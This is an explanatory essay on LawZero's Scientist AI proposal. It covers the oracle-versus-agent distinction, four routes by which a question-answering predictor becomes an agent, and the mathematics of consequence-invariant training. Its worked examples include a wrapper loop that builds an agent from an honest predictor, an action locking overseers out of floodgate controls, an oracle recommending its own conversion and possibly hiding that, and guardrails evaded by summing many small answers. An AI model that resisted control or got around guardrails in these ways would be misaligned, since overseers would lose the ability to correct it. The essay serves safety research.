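# Whether a question-answering AI can be kept from becoming an agent, and whether it can match agents in capability

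## Oracles, agents and the two questions in dispute

In writing about AI safety, an oracle is an AI system whose only outputs are answers to questions. An agent is a system that chooses actions because of the outcomes it expects from them. The leading AI companies are investing heavily in agents. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist, and LawZero, the nonprofit research organisation he founded in Montréal, instead want to build a kind of oracle called Scientist AI. People disagree about whether its builders and users can keep such a system from becoming an agent, and about whether it could be as capable as the agents it would compete with.

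A weather model is a simple oracle. Given this morning's pressure, wind and humidity, it returns a 70% chance of rain by nightfall. It would return the same figure whether the town needed rain or was about to flood. A second system, whose job is to keep the town dry, may contain the same weather model, but it uses the forecasts to choose actions such as opening a floodgate, ordering sandbags or telephoning the mayor. If its job were to fill the reservoir instead, it would choose different actions in the same weather. The second system is an agent because its actions depend on a target outcome, regardless of how well it predicts the weather.

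### Prediction, reward and posterior

Most current language models start with next-word pretraining. The developer shows the model a stretch of text, the model assigns a probability to every word that might come next, and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers to raise the probability of the word that did come next. Repeating this over a large part of the internet produces a good model of what people write. *The Scientist AI*, LawZero's non-technical overview of the design by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, describes two drawbacks of this method. Much of what people write is false, and because people write to persuade, sell and coordinate, a model of their text also picks up the patterns by which they pursue goals.

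In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, a person or a program gives each attempt a score, or reward, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring attempts more likely. Booth (2025), in *The Most-Cited Computer Scientist Has a Plan to Make AI More Trustworthy*, describes companies using it first to turn text models into chatbots, and then to build agents by rewarding the series of actions that solves a maths puzzle or a coding problem. Because the training depends only on the score, it also strengthens false answers that score well.

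Scientist AI has a different target, the Bayesian posterior, which is the set of probabilities that follow from a starting set of beliefs (the "prior") and the data. Suppose it rains on 30% of days, and the barometer falls before 80% of rainy days and 20% of dry ones. Out of 100 days, 24 have a falling barometer followed by rain (80% of 30) and 14 have a falling barometer and no rain (20% of 70). If the barometer fell this morning, the posterior probability of rain is therefore 24/38, or about 63%. The prior and the data determine that number, so a preference for dry weather plays no part in the calculation.

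In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) write the target as the posterior Pₙ(·) = P₀(· | Dₙ), where P₀ is the prior and Dₙ is a dataset of n examples. The predictor, which is the trained model at the core of the oracle, takes a context x and a statement y and returns Q(y | x), its estimate of the posterior probability that y is true. Statements can be in ordinary language, mathematics or code, so the same predictor could in principle assess statements about rain, drug trials and the security of a program. Its answers can still be wrong, because any fault in the prior or gap in the data carries over to the posterior, and a neural network with finite computing power only approximates that posterior. Bengio and colleagues call the predictor honest in the narrower sense that the effects of an answer play no part in determining it.

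### Three components of agency

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) breaks agency into three components, and a system can have more or less of each.

A system's affordances are the actions it can take and how much they let it affect the world. A weighing scale can only display a weight, a chess robot can move pieces on a board, and a language model with internet access can send email, query databases and run code. Bengio and colleagues place a person with locked-in syndrome at the bottom of the range, because that person, even if highly intelligent, cannot act on the world at all.

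Goal-directedness is the degree to which a system selects its outputs for the outcomes they cause. Formally, it is a broken symmetry in which, all else being equal, the system prefers one state of its environment to another, as a chess engine prefers winning to losing. A model of human text has no such preference of its own, but reinforcement learning can easily give it one, as can a prompt that describes a character with a goal. Bengio and colleagues do not count a classifier as goal-directed if it simply fits the frequencies in its data, but they say it has a preference if its designer made one category count double. The second case does not fit the definition well, since a skewed classifier favours an answer without necessarily favouring any state of the world. But it shows how strict they mean to be about arbitrary preferences introduced through training.

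Intelligence, the remaining component, covers learning, memory and the ability to reason from what one knows.

On their account, a system needs all three to pose the loss-of-control dangers they describe, so removing any one should prevent most of those dangers. A designer could limit intelligence, for instance by confining a system to driving a car, but a system that narrow is no use for general science. Scientist AI therefore keeps the intelligence and limits the other two. Its only affordance is returning probabilities, and its training is meant to leave it with no preference about their effects. Limiting one component should be enough, but Bengio and colleagues limit two because agency is a matter of degree and they want a margin in case one limit fails.

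The limit on affordances looks like the weaker of the two. Bengio and colleagues themselves observe that a system on an isolated computer can still affect the world through its human operators. An oracle that ministries and laboratories consulted every day would have great influence just by answering questions, and its influence would grow as its answers improved. The safety case therefore depends mostly on the system having no goals.

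### From the boxed oracle to Scientist AI

In *Thinking inside the box* (2012), Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom defined an Oracle AI as one that does not act in the world except by answering questions. They examined ways to control a superintelligent oracle whose goals might be flawed, and concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would remain potentially dangerous.

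That same year, Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, objected to the picture of an agent trapped in a box. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, a critique of a research group concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, Karnofsky proposed "tool AI" as a better model. The example was Google Maps, which scores many possible routes and displays the best one. It has no motives, and so no reason to trick the driver. Karnofsky described the tool and the agent as two sets of instructions. Both first calculate which action A would maximise some parameter P, given the existing data D. The tool then displays the calculation for a person to consider, while the agent carries out A. Karnofsky thought that programmers could keep the two steps apart in most or all modern software, and took this as grounds for optimism. But the same separation would also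 let a programmer turn a tool into an agent by replacing "display" with "execute".

Bengio and colleagues took up the idea of an oracle again in February 2025. By then, the worry had been traced more specifically to pretraining on human text and to reinforcement learning. They proposed a system that combines a world model, which generates theories to explain observations, with an inference machine, which uses those theories to answer questions. They foresaw it speeding up science, checking the actions of less trustworthy agents, and helping researchers build more intelligent systems safely.

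LawZero (2025) announced its founding on 3 June, with a technical team of over 15 researchers and a nonprofit structure intended to insulate it from market and government pressures. In *Introducing LawZero*, Bengio compared the planned system to a psychologist, who can study a sociopath without acting like one. He wrote that the organisation also aimed to find out whether safe agents could be designed on this foundation. LawZero's programme has thus included agents from the start, and the dispute is partly about which part of a system should have agency.

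Bengio and colleagues published the formal version in June 2026 and revised it on 14 July. It separates the predictor from the code around it. A scaffold is ordinary program code that decides what to ask the model and what to do with the answers. A guardrail is a check that estimates the harm an output or action would cause and blocks it if the estimate exceeds a set threshold. In an example from *AI Safety* (2026), a scaffold proposes deploying a software patch and the predictor forecasts the likely consequences. Earlier work on oracles mostly sought to contain a superintelligence once it existed, whereas Bengio and colleagues want to train the system so that it is unlikely to develop preferences at all. They prove a bound on the chance that training yields a dangerous predictor, under assumptions that a later section examines.

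Much of this is still a plan. The 2026 paper specifies what the processing of the training data must achieve but not which algorithm should do it, and Fornasiere and colleagues describe the work as under way.

### Four routes from oracle to agent

The question of whether an oracle can stay an oracle covers at least four worries. They need different remedies, and an answer to one does not necessarily address the others.

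Someone can wrap the oracle in a scaffold. A short program could ask the weather model how likely the town is to be dry at dawn under each possible floodgate setting, apply the best setting, take new readings and ask again. The weather model is unchanged and still only answers questions, but the combination pursues a goal. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues described such a setup, in which a user repeatedly asks what an agent would do to achieve some end, and external code carries out the replies and feeds back the new observations. They noted that a user might do this inadvertently.

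A single answer can also be enough if it contains a plan or the design of an agent. An engineer might ask for a complete flood-control program and then run it, or a malicious user might ask how to build a weapon and follow the steps by hand. Restricting the oracle to factual questions does not remove the problem, since "what would an expert chemist do in my position?" is a factual question. Fornasiere and colleagues recognise this and suggest that a public version should refuse questions about agents' behaviour and use a second copy of the system to filter out harmful requests.

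Training itself could also give the oracle goals that nobody intended. Suppose the weather model's developers rewarded it whenever the town stayed dry on the day after a forecast. It would come to overstate the chance of rain, because alarming forecasts get people to lay sandbags. It would still look like a forecaster from the outside. Imitation of human authors could have a similar effect without any reward, and chance conceivably could too. Training is the only one of the four routes that the 2026 theorem addresses.

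The last worry applies even if the oracle has no hidden goal. A published forecast can change the thing it forecasts, which researchers call performative prediction. Suppose the oracle has to estimate the chance that the town's shops run out of sandbags. Announcing 95% would start a rush that empties the shelves, whereas after 5% nobody would hurry and the shelves would stay full. Either forecast would prove about right, so the oracle cannot choose between them on accuracy alone, and whatever determines its choice also determines whether the shops run out. Bengio and colleagues noted in 2025 that even a purely predictive system might in effect choose among self-fulfilling prophecies.

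No training method can rule out scaffolds or extracted plans, because both work well with an honest predictor, perhaps better than with a dishonest one. Bengio and colleagues accept this. Their 2026 guarantees cover misalignment that arises inside the predictor and explicitly exclude human misuse and the safety of agents that people build on top of it. Even if their proof is correct, oracles could still end up as parts of agents.

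### Whether a system without goals could compete

Closing all four routes would matter little if agents could do far more than question-answering systems, because companies and governments would go on building agents. Bengio and colleagues argued in 2025 that commercial and military competition already favors more autonomous systems. Booth reported in June 2025 that LawZero had raised nearly $30 million, whereas the technology giants had spent roughly $200 billion on AI the year before. A safer design that was much less capable than an agent would need regulation or an international agreement behind it, though one that was nearly as capable might be adopted without either.

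There are obvious reasons to expect a question-answering AI to be less capable than an agent. An agent can run an experiment, see what happens and try something else. When two theories fit all past observations equally well, Scientist AI averages over both and, as Fornasiere and colleagues put it, has no drive to settle the matter by intervening in the world. Agents may also benefit more from training. Booth credits the rewarding of successful action sequences with raising the best model's score on a test of real software engineering problems from 2% at the start of 2024 to 71.7% that December. Those results were early, but an AI barred from learning from consequences might miss such gains. The essayist Gwern Branwen stated the general conclusion in the title of an essay, *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*.

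Bengio and colleagues reply that the predictor need not do everything itself. A scaffold can search databases, run simulations and pass the results back as further context, while people or openly written code decide what to do. They also hold that probabilistic predictions can be turned into experimental designs without a reinforcement learning agent. But they say their safety argument no longer applies once the predictor itself learns from the downstream results of its own interactions. The dispute is therefore over how much of an agent's skill comes from that kind of learning, and how much a good enough predictor could supply with ordinary code around it.

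Even if Scientist AI is used only as a guardrail, the question of whether it can match agents in capability remains. Bengio and colleagues require a guardrail to be at least as cognitively capable as the system it guards, since a cleverer agent could find a way past it. If prediction without goals falls well behind agents in capability, so does the guardrail. The most natural way to catch up is to hand more of the work to the scaffold, but that makes the whole system more of an agent.

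## The argument that anyone can turn an oracle into an agent

Even if training goes perfectly and the predictor has no goals, a programmer can still build an agent around it with a short loop of ordinary code. The programmer can use the predictor to estimate how likely each available action is to bring about a given outcome, and then needs only a rule for choosing an action. The simplest rule is to choose the one most likely to bring about that outcome.

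### The query-and-choose loop

The loop is a very small scaffold, or wrapper, and it repeats five steps:

1. List the actions available now.
2. For each one, ask the predictor how probable the goal is if someone takes that action.
3. Take the action with the highest probability.
4. Observe the result and add it to the record.
5. Go back to the first step, until the goal comes about or time runs out.

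The predictor takes part only in the second step. If Q(y | x) is its probability for y given x, the wrapper chooses the action a that maximises

Q(goal | do(a), context).

The context is whatever the wrapper has observed so far. The notation do(a), which comes from Judea Pearl's work on causality, means that someone sets the action from outside, rather than learning that it happened. Suppose that the floodgate operators have mostly opened the gate on stormy nights, and that the town flooded on 60 of the 100 nights when they opened it. A predictor that reported only this pattern would give the town a 40% chance of staying dry with the gate open, and a wrapper that relied on it might keep the gate shut in every storm. With do(a), the predictor instead estimates what would happen if someone opened the gate tonight, with the storm already on its way.

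Suppose the goal is for the town to be dry at dawn. The predictor gives 0.20 for leaving the gate shut, 0.55 for laying sandbags and 0.70 for opening the gate, so the wrapper opens the gate. If the gate jams halfway, that fact goes into the context for the next round. The predictor might then give 0.60 for laying sandbags and 0.35 for forcing the gate, so the wrapper would switch to sandbags even though nobody wrote a rule about jammed gates.

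A developer cannot easily remove the predictor's ability to forecast the effects of actions. Without it, the predictor would be harder to misuse but would not work as a guardrail. A guardrail blocks an action a when Q(harm | do(a), context) is above a threshold. Someone could turn it into an agent by replacing the harm with a goal and taking the action with the highest probability. Bengio and colleagues require training to give a minimum weight to questions about the harm that releasing an answer would cause, so that the predictor learns to answer them well.

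Marcus Hutter's *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* describes an older theoretical version of this construction, in which an agent sends outputs to an environment and receives observations and rewards. If the agent knows the true probabilities of those inputs given its outputs, a formula picks the outputs with the highest expected total reward, which formally solves the problem of maximising utility. The remaining problems are finding the probabilities, which a good enough predictor would largely solve, and getting enough computing power to apply the formula.

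In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, the host Rob Wiblin brought up the criticism that it would be too easy to turn the oracle into an agent by asking it whether each action would accomplish a goal and choosing accordingly. Bengio agreed that this method can produce a policy, or rule for choosing actions. LawZero intends to build guarded agents on the same principle.

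### The cost of looking ahead

Many goals take a sequence of moves, and the number of possible sequences grows very fast with their length. Suppose the gate has five settings and the wrapper can change it once an hour through a ten-hour night. That makes 5¹⁰, or about 9.8 million, complete plans. At a hundred queries a second, scoring them all would take 27 hours, much longer than the night. The wrapper could also do better than a fixed plan, because the right setting at midnight depends on how the river has changed since dusk. If each hour's reading can be either "rising" or "falling", every step has ten branches and the full tree has ten billion paths.

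Choosing greedily takes far fewer queries. Each hour the wrapper scores the five settings and takes the best, which comes to 50 queries for the night. How well this works depends on how the predictor models the later gate settings, which the formula doesn't specify. The chance of a dry dawn given a half-open gate at dusk depends on those settings too. If the records show that the night crew leaves the gate wherever it finds it, the prediction will probably be based on the crew doing the same tonight. The wrapper then picks the setting that would be best if that crew controlled the gate afterward, and it can miss a plan whose first step looks bad by itself. For example, emptying the upper reservoir at dusk might raise the river for an hour but make room for the midnight storm. If the predictor gives a low probability to anyone shutting the gate in time, that move gets a low score.

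The programmer can fix this by adding to the context that every later hour will use the best available setting. To answer accurately, the predictor must now account for a whole night of good decisions, so it does the planning itself. Chess is the extreme case, because a program that only grades moves by the chance of winning against good play becomes a strong player once another line of code plays the top-graded move. As a compromise, a wrapper can keep only the 20 best partial plans each hour and extend those, which takes 830 queries over the night.

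So the computation needed to look ahead is not much of a barrier. A better predictor can do more of it internally, so the wrapper that turns the predictor into an agent can be simpler. A poor predictor makes a poor agent, partly because the highest of many estimates is often an overestimate. That hardly matters with three options, but with 9.8 million, the winning plan may rank first because the predictor overestimated it.

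### What the wrapper has to supply

The predictor provides none of the other parts of an agent. Someone has to state the goal, though one sentence is enough if the predictor takes ordinary language. Listing the candidate actions is harder. A floodgate has only a handful of settings, but a company that wants higher profits could send any email, hire any person or write any program, and no list could include them all.

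Bengio and colleagues faced the same difficulty in 2025 when describing how a non-agentic system could plan experiments, since nobody can list every possible experiment either. They use a second neural network to propose experiments. Each experiment is scored by its information gain, which is how much its result is expected to narrow down the competing theories, and the network learns to propose higher-scoring experiments more often. To estimate the score, the system samples a candidate experiment, a theory from its posterior, and a result that the theory predicts for that experiment. It repeats this many times and trains an estimator on the samples.

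The method would work just as well if the score were the probability that the goal comes about, and it would then generate promising actions. This generator is closer to an agent than the predictor is, because its training selects outputs for their expected effects. A user who could not train a generator might ask an existing language model for fifty suggestions and have the predictor rank them.

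The wrapper also needs a way to act on the world, such as a link to the gate's motor, an email account, some money, or a person who does what it recommends. Most people with a computer can arrange some of this, but what the resulting agent can do could range from ordering sandbags for a hobbyist to moving an army for a ministry.

Finally, an agent needs memory. The predictor is stateless, which means that its output depends only on the current query. Bengio and colleagues count this as a safeguard, because an agent normally carries its goals and its picture of its situation from one moment to the next. But the wrapper can supply memory by writing each action and result to a text file and pasting the file into the next query. Statelessness makes it harder for a predictor to pursue a long plan of its own across many queries, but it doesn't stop the wrapper from carrying out a plan. The wrapper's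 owner can at least read that plan in the file.

### When the answer is itself a plan

A user can also skip the loop and ask for a complete plan. In *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute, interpreted Karnofsky's tool AI as a system that produces such plans and called it a planning oracle.

In *Tools want to become agents*, Armstrong argued that a question-answering AI would tend to recommend its own conversion into an agent. If someone asks it for the best way to reach a goal with the resources at hand, such as energy, money and social power, the best plan is the one that uses those resources most effectively. The AI is itself one of those resources, and possibly a uniquely effective one. For almost any goal, then, the best plan is some version of "turn me into an agent with that goal", and the smarter the AI, the better this plan becomes.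 The plan need not be explicit about this. It might copy the AI's software into an agent, turn the AI into an agent as a side effect of something complicated, or arrange for people to consult the AI constantly and always follow its advice.

In a passage reproduced in *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, Karnofsky had objected to describing a tool as "wanting" something. He considered this a category error because neither step of a tool's program is an instruction to maximise anything. The objection doesn't affect most of Armstrong's argument, which requires only that the system search for the best plan and that turning the system into an agent be, in fact, a very good plan. An honest system would then report that plan. Armstrong's further suggestion that the AI might conceal this part of the plan does depend on the AI having preferences.

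The assumption that conversion is the best plan is easier to attack. It holds only if an agent would do the job much better than people who question the system and act on its answers. Anyone who believes that oracles can match agents in capability should expect an honest oracle to recommend conversion less often. In the discussion under Armstrong's post, a defender of the argument granted that it was certain only in a toy setting, with a choice between one tool design and one agent design. Working out how far it applied to real systems was "a much longer project".

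A commenter there also proposed a remedy: tell the tool to do some finite thing and stop. The reply was that "suggest a plan and stop" still allows the tool to suggest a plan that turns it into an agent. *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a forum post about the 2025 proposal, similarly argues that if someone asked Scientist AI how to cure cancer, it would return a series of steps that could include making an agent to work on cancer. The person asking might not want an agent, or even notice that the steps include one.

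This objection does not literally apply to the predictor, which only estimates the probability of statements it is given and so cannot produce a plan itself. But a system that answers requests for plans must also have a component that writes candidate plans, and the predictor then estimates how likely each one is to work. If building an agent would work, an accurate predictor will give that plan a high probability of success.

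The danger also depends on how the user puts the question. "Which plan is most likely to succeed?" is the maximisation all over again. "Given that the town stayed dry, what did it do?" sounds more innocent, and sometimes it is. By Bayes' rule, the answer weights each plan by its chance of success and by how likely the town was to try it in the first place:

Q(plan | goal) ∝ Q(goal | plan) × Q(plan).

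Suppose that, whatever the weather, the town would leave the gate shut 70% of the time, lay sandbags 25% of the time and open the gate 5% of the time. If these measures succeed with probability 0.20, 0.55 and 0.70, multiplying each measure's frequency by its success rate gives 0.14, 0.1375 and 0.035. Scaled to sum to 1, these make the answer a shut gate with 45% probability, sandbags with 44% and an open gate with 11%, so the question mostly returns what people usually do. In a much worse storm, where the three measures succeed with probability 0.001, 0.01 and 0.60, the same calculation gives the open gate 90%. When a goal is hard enough, asking what was done given that somebody achieved it returns whatever works, even if people would rarely do it.

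Bengio and colleagues wrote in 2025 that asking the system for action plans could bring back the risks of instrumental goals, which are subgoals, such as gaining power, that help with almost any other aim. This could happen even without a reward function. Sampling high-probability plans might mimic reward maximisation, and a goal that is hard to reach within the safety rules might yield plans that exploit loopholes in them. One of their remedies is a guardrail that blocks questions with a very improbable premise, especially where harm could result. In the second storm, the premise that the town stayed dry has a probability of about 3%, and a cure for cancer within a year would presumably be far less likely. A strict guardrail would therefore block help with many of the ambitious goals for which people most want such a system.

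### Whether agency lies in the oracle or in its use

Some critics conclude that anyone who acts on an oracle's advice, even by running an experiment it suggests, has turned it into an agent. Defenders reply that a standard of truth determines the oracle's answers, however people use them.

To test this, suppose the town council announces that it will do the opposite of whatever the system recommends. An agent that aims to keep the town dry and knows about the announcement will reverse its recommendation. The predictor still returns 0.70 for opening the gate, because the announcement doesn't change what an open gate does to the water. Powerful agents are worrying largely because their outputs adapt to other people's efforts to stop them. Leaving aside predictions that change what they predict, an oracle that meets its specification does not adapt in this way, so the sweeping conclusion is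 wrong.

The combined system adapts to obstacles even though the predictor inside it does not. If the council padlocks the gate, the wrapper switches to sandbags. Honest forecasts make the system better at adapting, including to human interference. Suppose the council tends to close the gate too early, and one candidate action is to open the gate and lock the council out of the controls. An accurate predictor might give that action 0.74, against 0.70 for opening the gate alone. The wrapper picks the action with the higher number and so resists human control, without any ill will or false statement from the predictor.

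Another defence is that the owner of a predictor can choose whether to turn it into an agent. A company that trains a capable system for years on outcomes in the world, such as its own share price, will almost certainly end up with an agent. A company with a predictor can leave it unwrapped, or wrap it for an hour and then delete the wrapper. This is an advantage for a careful owner, but a weaker one for everybody else, because a single careless or hostile owner may be enough to cause harm. If 1,000 organisations each had a 1% chance of building a dangerous wrapper in a given year, and decided independently, the chance that none of them would build one is about 0.004%.

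Another commenter on Armstrong's post asked how to stop people from adding agency to a tool bit by bit, when each addition looks sensible at the time. The town could end up with an agent without the council ever voting to have one. It might let the software make small changes to the gate at night, then larger ones, and then let it order sandbags within a budget, with each step saving someone a phone call.

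Defenders also say that a plan is dangerous only if something has selected it for its effects, so a plan that describes what a typical engineer would do carries a typical engineer's risks. This seems right, and it makes a single requested plan less worrying than a loop that keeps correcting itself. But the selection can come from outside the predictor, for instance from the wording of the question, a generator of actions, or a user who collects forty plans and keeps the highest-scoring one.

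*Tools versus agents*, a forum post on Karnofsky's distinction, gives an example of what such a selection might produce. An AI asked to prevent human suffering comes up with two plans, one to kill everybody and the other to cure all diseases and make everyone young and immortal. Both satisfy the goal as worded, and an honest predictor could give the first a very high probability of success. A person who read both plans would reject the first, which is a good reason to prefer a system that displays plans to one that executes them. That reason is weaker when nobody can check the plan. A user who asks what code to put in a robot and gets back 20,000 lines will probably install them without checking.

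### What the proponents concede

Bengio and colleagues dispute little of this. Their 2025 paper sets out to examine how Scientist AI could acquire agentic properties through "deliberate modification or unintended emergent behavior", but it deals almost entirely with unintended agency. Its remedies include a training objective with no connection to real-world outcomes and a prior that counts against theories with hidden agendas. These act on the predictor, and none would stop a user from writing a loop around it. Bengio and colleagues stress that technical solutions alone cannot deal with misuse, which also calls for legislation and treaties. They add that humanity might need a safe superintelligent agent to defend it, partly because hostile actors might turn a non-agentic AI into a dangerous agent.

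The 2026 guarantees do not rule out such a loop either, but Bengio and colleagues require every choice the scaffold makes to follow explicit, audited criteria, so that people can inspect whatever agency the system has. Developers who want the guarantee have a reason to comply, unlike someone who wants to use an agent for fraud.

Bengio and colleagues also point out that many acceptable answers could combine into a large effect, which a loop would exploit. Their guardrail withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds (the natural logarithm of the odds) of a specified harm by a set amount. Suppose this limit is slightly above 0.1, each of the 50 answers in the greedy loop raises the log-odds by 0.1, and the effects add up. The guardrail would release every answer, and the odds of harm would rise about 148-fold. They therefore treat the safety of the whole sequence as a separate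 condition, which someone has to check or assume for each deployment.

Bengio told 80,000 Hours that somebody who wanted AIs to replace humanity could "just remove the guardrail" or tell the AI to fend for itself. He now thinks that a small group using AI to seize power is probably a more likely catastrophe than loss of control, partly because he sees a way to avoid unintended loss of control.

### The model and the whole system

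Keeping the model itself from becoming an agent can mean keeping it honest in the narrow sense that its answers do not depend on their effects. Training might achieve this, and wrapping the model in a loop would not undo it, because the loop does not change the model's weights, the internal numbers set by training. The property would be useful even inside an agent, because the stated goal would be text that people can read and change, and the predictor's answers would not be aimed at protecting that goal. However, the property lasts only while the weights stay the same. Anyone with a copy of them could train the model further with rewards for outcomes, and the safety argument would then no longer apply.

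No property of the predictor alone can guarantee that the whole system is not an agent. Whether it is one depends on who can query the predictor and how often, what equipment acts on the answers, and whether a person decides before anything happens. *AI Safety* therefore places Scientist AI within a wider arrangement with independent verification and operational controls.

A developer that keeps the weights on its own servers can limit the number of queries, look for long runs of questions about the same goal, and turn away customers who connect the answers to machinery. Filtering single questions would achieve less, because "Will the town stay dry if we open the gate?" is the same question whether a mayor asks it or a program asks it in a loop. The developer loses these controls over any copy of the weights that it publishes or that someone steals.

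## The mathematical case that training can keep goals out of a predictor

Securing a predictor's weights does not remove any goals it acquired during training. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that his approach rests on the idea that "if we can bake honesty into AI, we can get safety". In their mathematical case for this, Bengio and colleagues choose the data and the objective so that nothing in training rewards having a goal, and then argue that a predictor is very unlikely to end up with a dangerous goal by chance.

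Fornasiere and colleagues describe training as a path between two harmless points. The network starts with random weights, so it initially lacks the intelligence and coordination that a persistent goal requires. Training moves it toward the Bayesian posterior, which encodes no preference among outcomes. Goals could still appear along the way, and every real training run stops before it reaches the posterior.

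### Recording who said what

Before training, the developer rewrites every record in the data as either a factual observation or a communication act, a step called contextualization. Factual observations are direct measurements, the outputs of programs that someone has run, and proven statements. Every other record becomes a communication act, which states that a particular source said something at a particular time and place. For example, "Hello!" is neither true nor false, but "Yoshua Bengio said 'Hello!'" is one or the other, so the predictor can learn from it.

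Bengio and colleagues take an example from the Flat Earth Society, whose FAQ states that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward at 9.8 m/s². The dataset would record that the Society said so in 2025, which is true whatever the shape of the Earth. The predictor would treat the claim itself as a separate hypothesis and should give it a negligible probability, because it conflicts with most of the other data.

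Fornasiere and colleagues imagine someone flooding the internet with the sentence "the Earth is flat". Each copy would make a next-word model more likely to write that sentence. A contextualized predictor instead compares how likely a post would be if the Earth were flat with how likely it would be if it were not. A committed believer would post the same thing either way, so the ratio of the two probabilities is 1, and a million of the believer's posts would not change the predictor's probability that the Earth is flat.

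The labels alone do not guarantee this result. Ten thousand accounts run by one person look like ten thousand sources. Suppose each account posts once, and each post is 1% more likely if the Earth is flat than if it is round. A predictor that treated the posts as independent evidence would multiply the odds of a flat Earth by about 10⁴³. The predictor therefore also has to work out which sources are copying others, using only the same data.

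Someone also has to decide what counts as a fact. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* lists "smoking increases the risk of lung cancer" among factual statements, but later reserves factual wording for measurements, program outputs and proven mathematics. Bengio and colleagues want published scientific theories entered as communication acts, which record only that somebody said something, so that the predictor can doubt the current consensus. The predictor treats factual records as certain, so it would reason from any error in them, and no later evidence could correct it. Bengio and colleagues expect rare mistakes of this sort and recommend data-quality checks, but they have no finished algorithm for deciding which statements to record as facts.

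### Making facts explain what people say

A predictor trained mostly on communication acts could learn only who says what. To prevent this, Bengio and colleagues add a second network, the Explainer, which proposes latent variables in the form of unobserved statements that might explain a record. When a record contains someone's claim that x, the Explainer must include "x is true" among these statements.

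For example, a lock-keeper might record in a log that the river was above the danger mark at midnight. The entry is a communication act, and the Explainer has to propose the statement that the river really was above the mark. If the predictor assigns this statement a probability of 0.3, and assigns such an entry a probability of 0.9 if the river was high and 0.05 if it was not, the entry's total probability is 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.305. Training raises the probability of records that did occur, and one way to do that here is to raise the 0.3. Training can therefore change the probability of a statement about the river that nobody observed directly. Given the entry, the probability that the river was high is 0.27/0.305, or about 89%.

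This arithmetic does not guarantee that the latent statement keeps its literal meaning. "The river was high" could come to mean "lock-keepers would say the river was high", which predicts the log equally well. Bengio and colleagues expect training to favour the literal meaning because one fact about the river also explains the gauge downstream, the neighbour's wet cellar and a complaint to the council, whereas a meaning tied to lock-keepers would need a separate explanation for each. They call this an assumption and suggest tests, such as asking about the same claim in both forms, in paraphrase and in translation.

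The assumption looks safest where measurements exist. It is weaker for an untested belief that everybody shares, because the records would look the same whether the belief is true or only widely held. Bengio and colleagues want the predictor to report uncertainty in such cases.

*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* objects that any system trained on human writing can end up playing a malicious character. Contextualization is meant to prevent this. The predictor must still model malicious people to predict what they write, but the training data presents their words as events to explain, and factual questions are about what is true rather than what someone would write. Whether a network separates the two as cleanly as the notation does is an empirical question.

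### A loss with its minimum at the posterior

Training needs a loss, a number that measures how far the predictor Q is from its target, the posterior Pₙ. Bengio and colleagues require a loss J that is zero when Q equals Pₙ on every question and positive otherwise.

In the earlier barometer example, the posterior probability of rain was about 63%. If the loss is the extra logarithmic penalty that a forecast incurs compared with the posterior, a forecast of 63% has a loss of zero, 50% has a loss of 0.035, and 90% has a loss of 0.257. A forecaster who exaggerates to get people to lay sandbags therefore incurs a higher loss, which isn't reduced if people lay them.

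Nobody can calculate the true posterior for most interesting questions, so the developer cannot compare the predictor's answers with it. Bengio and colleagues propose training the predictor to remove inconsistencies among its probabilities, the prior and the data. They state the properties that the loss must have but do not give a complete method for computing it.

### Training on a fixed dataset

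Training must also be consequence-invariant, which means that no part of the process may reward, penalise, rank or select a predictor for the actual, predicted or desired effects of using its answers. This includes choosing which saved version to release. A developer who chose a version because its forecasts had led to fewer floods would break the rule, even with good intentions.

The dataset stays fixed throughout a training run. If the predictor's forecasts later change how the town uses its floodgate, a developer may record those events and train a new predictor on the larger dataset, but they do not affect the current run.

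The predictor can still learn to forecast consequences, including those of its own answers, but training gives it no credit when those consequences are good. LawZero uses a footballer to illustrate the incentive that the rule removes. A player for Brazil who wants to predict the World Cup accurately can predict that Brazil will lose and then throw the game. A predictor scored on records of past matches gains nothing by influencing the next one.

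One way to build such a loss is to split it in two. The first part learns explanations from past data, and the second uses those explanations to make forecasts. A stop-gradient, which blocks the training signal at a chosen point, keeps the forecasts from altering the explanations. Bengio and colleagues have not yet shown that this construction satisfies their formal definition.

The formal definition of consequence-invariance uses a shuffle that swaps possible futures for one another but leaves the past and every prior probability unchanged. For example, it could swap heads and tails for all future tosses of a fair coin. Training is consequence-invariant if it treats each predictor exactly as it treats that predictor's shuffled counterpart. A loss with a bonus for bringing about heads would fail this test, because the bonus would go to the wrong predictor after the swap.

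### What the invariance rules out in a random walk

Bengio and colleagues illustrate the definition with a walker who starts at zero on a number line and moves one step left or right at a time. The predictor forecasts the chance of a step to the right, and publishing any forecast between 25% and 75% makes it come true. (The formula in the July 2026 version has the direction reversed, so that a forecast of 70% would produce a 30% chance, but the accompanying text makes the intention clear.)

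A predictor could use these forecasts to steer the walker. To bring it to +3, the predictor would forecast a 70% chance of a step to the right whenever the walker is below +3 and a 30% chance whenever it is above. The forecasts would all be accurate, and the walker would hover around +3.

Now reflect the number line so that left and right change places. The reflection preserves the prior, so a consequence-invariant predictor must give matching answers to matching questions. Its forecast of a step to the right at +1 must equal its forecast of a step to the left at −1. If b(z) is the amount by which the forecast of a step to the right at position z exceeds one half, the condition is

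b(−z) = −b(z), and therefore b(0) = 0.

The predictor that steers toward +3 has b(−1), b(0) and b(1) all equal to +0.2, so it breaks the condition. No consequence-invariant predictor can lead the walker to +3 from both sides.

A predictor that satisfies the condition can still lead the walker to zero. For example, one that always forecasts a 75% chance of a step toward zero has b(1) = −0.25 and b(−1) = +0.25. The walker would then spend about 78% of its time at zero or one step away. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the invariance does not exclude symmetric targets. A predictor that pulled the walker toward whichever of +3 and −3 was nearer would also satisfy the condition.

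In a second version, the walker moves around a ring from an unknown random starting position. The positions are then interchangeable, so an invariant predictor cannot favour any of them, and this protection is strongest when the possible outcomes are most alike.

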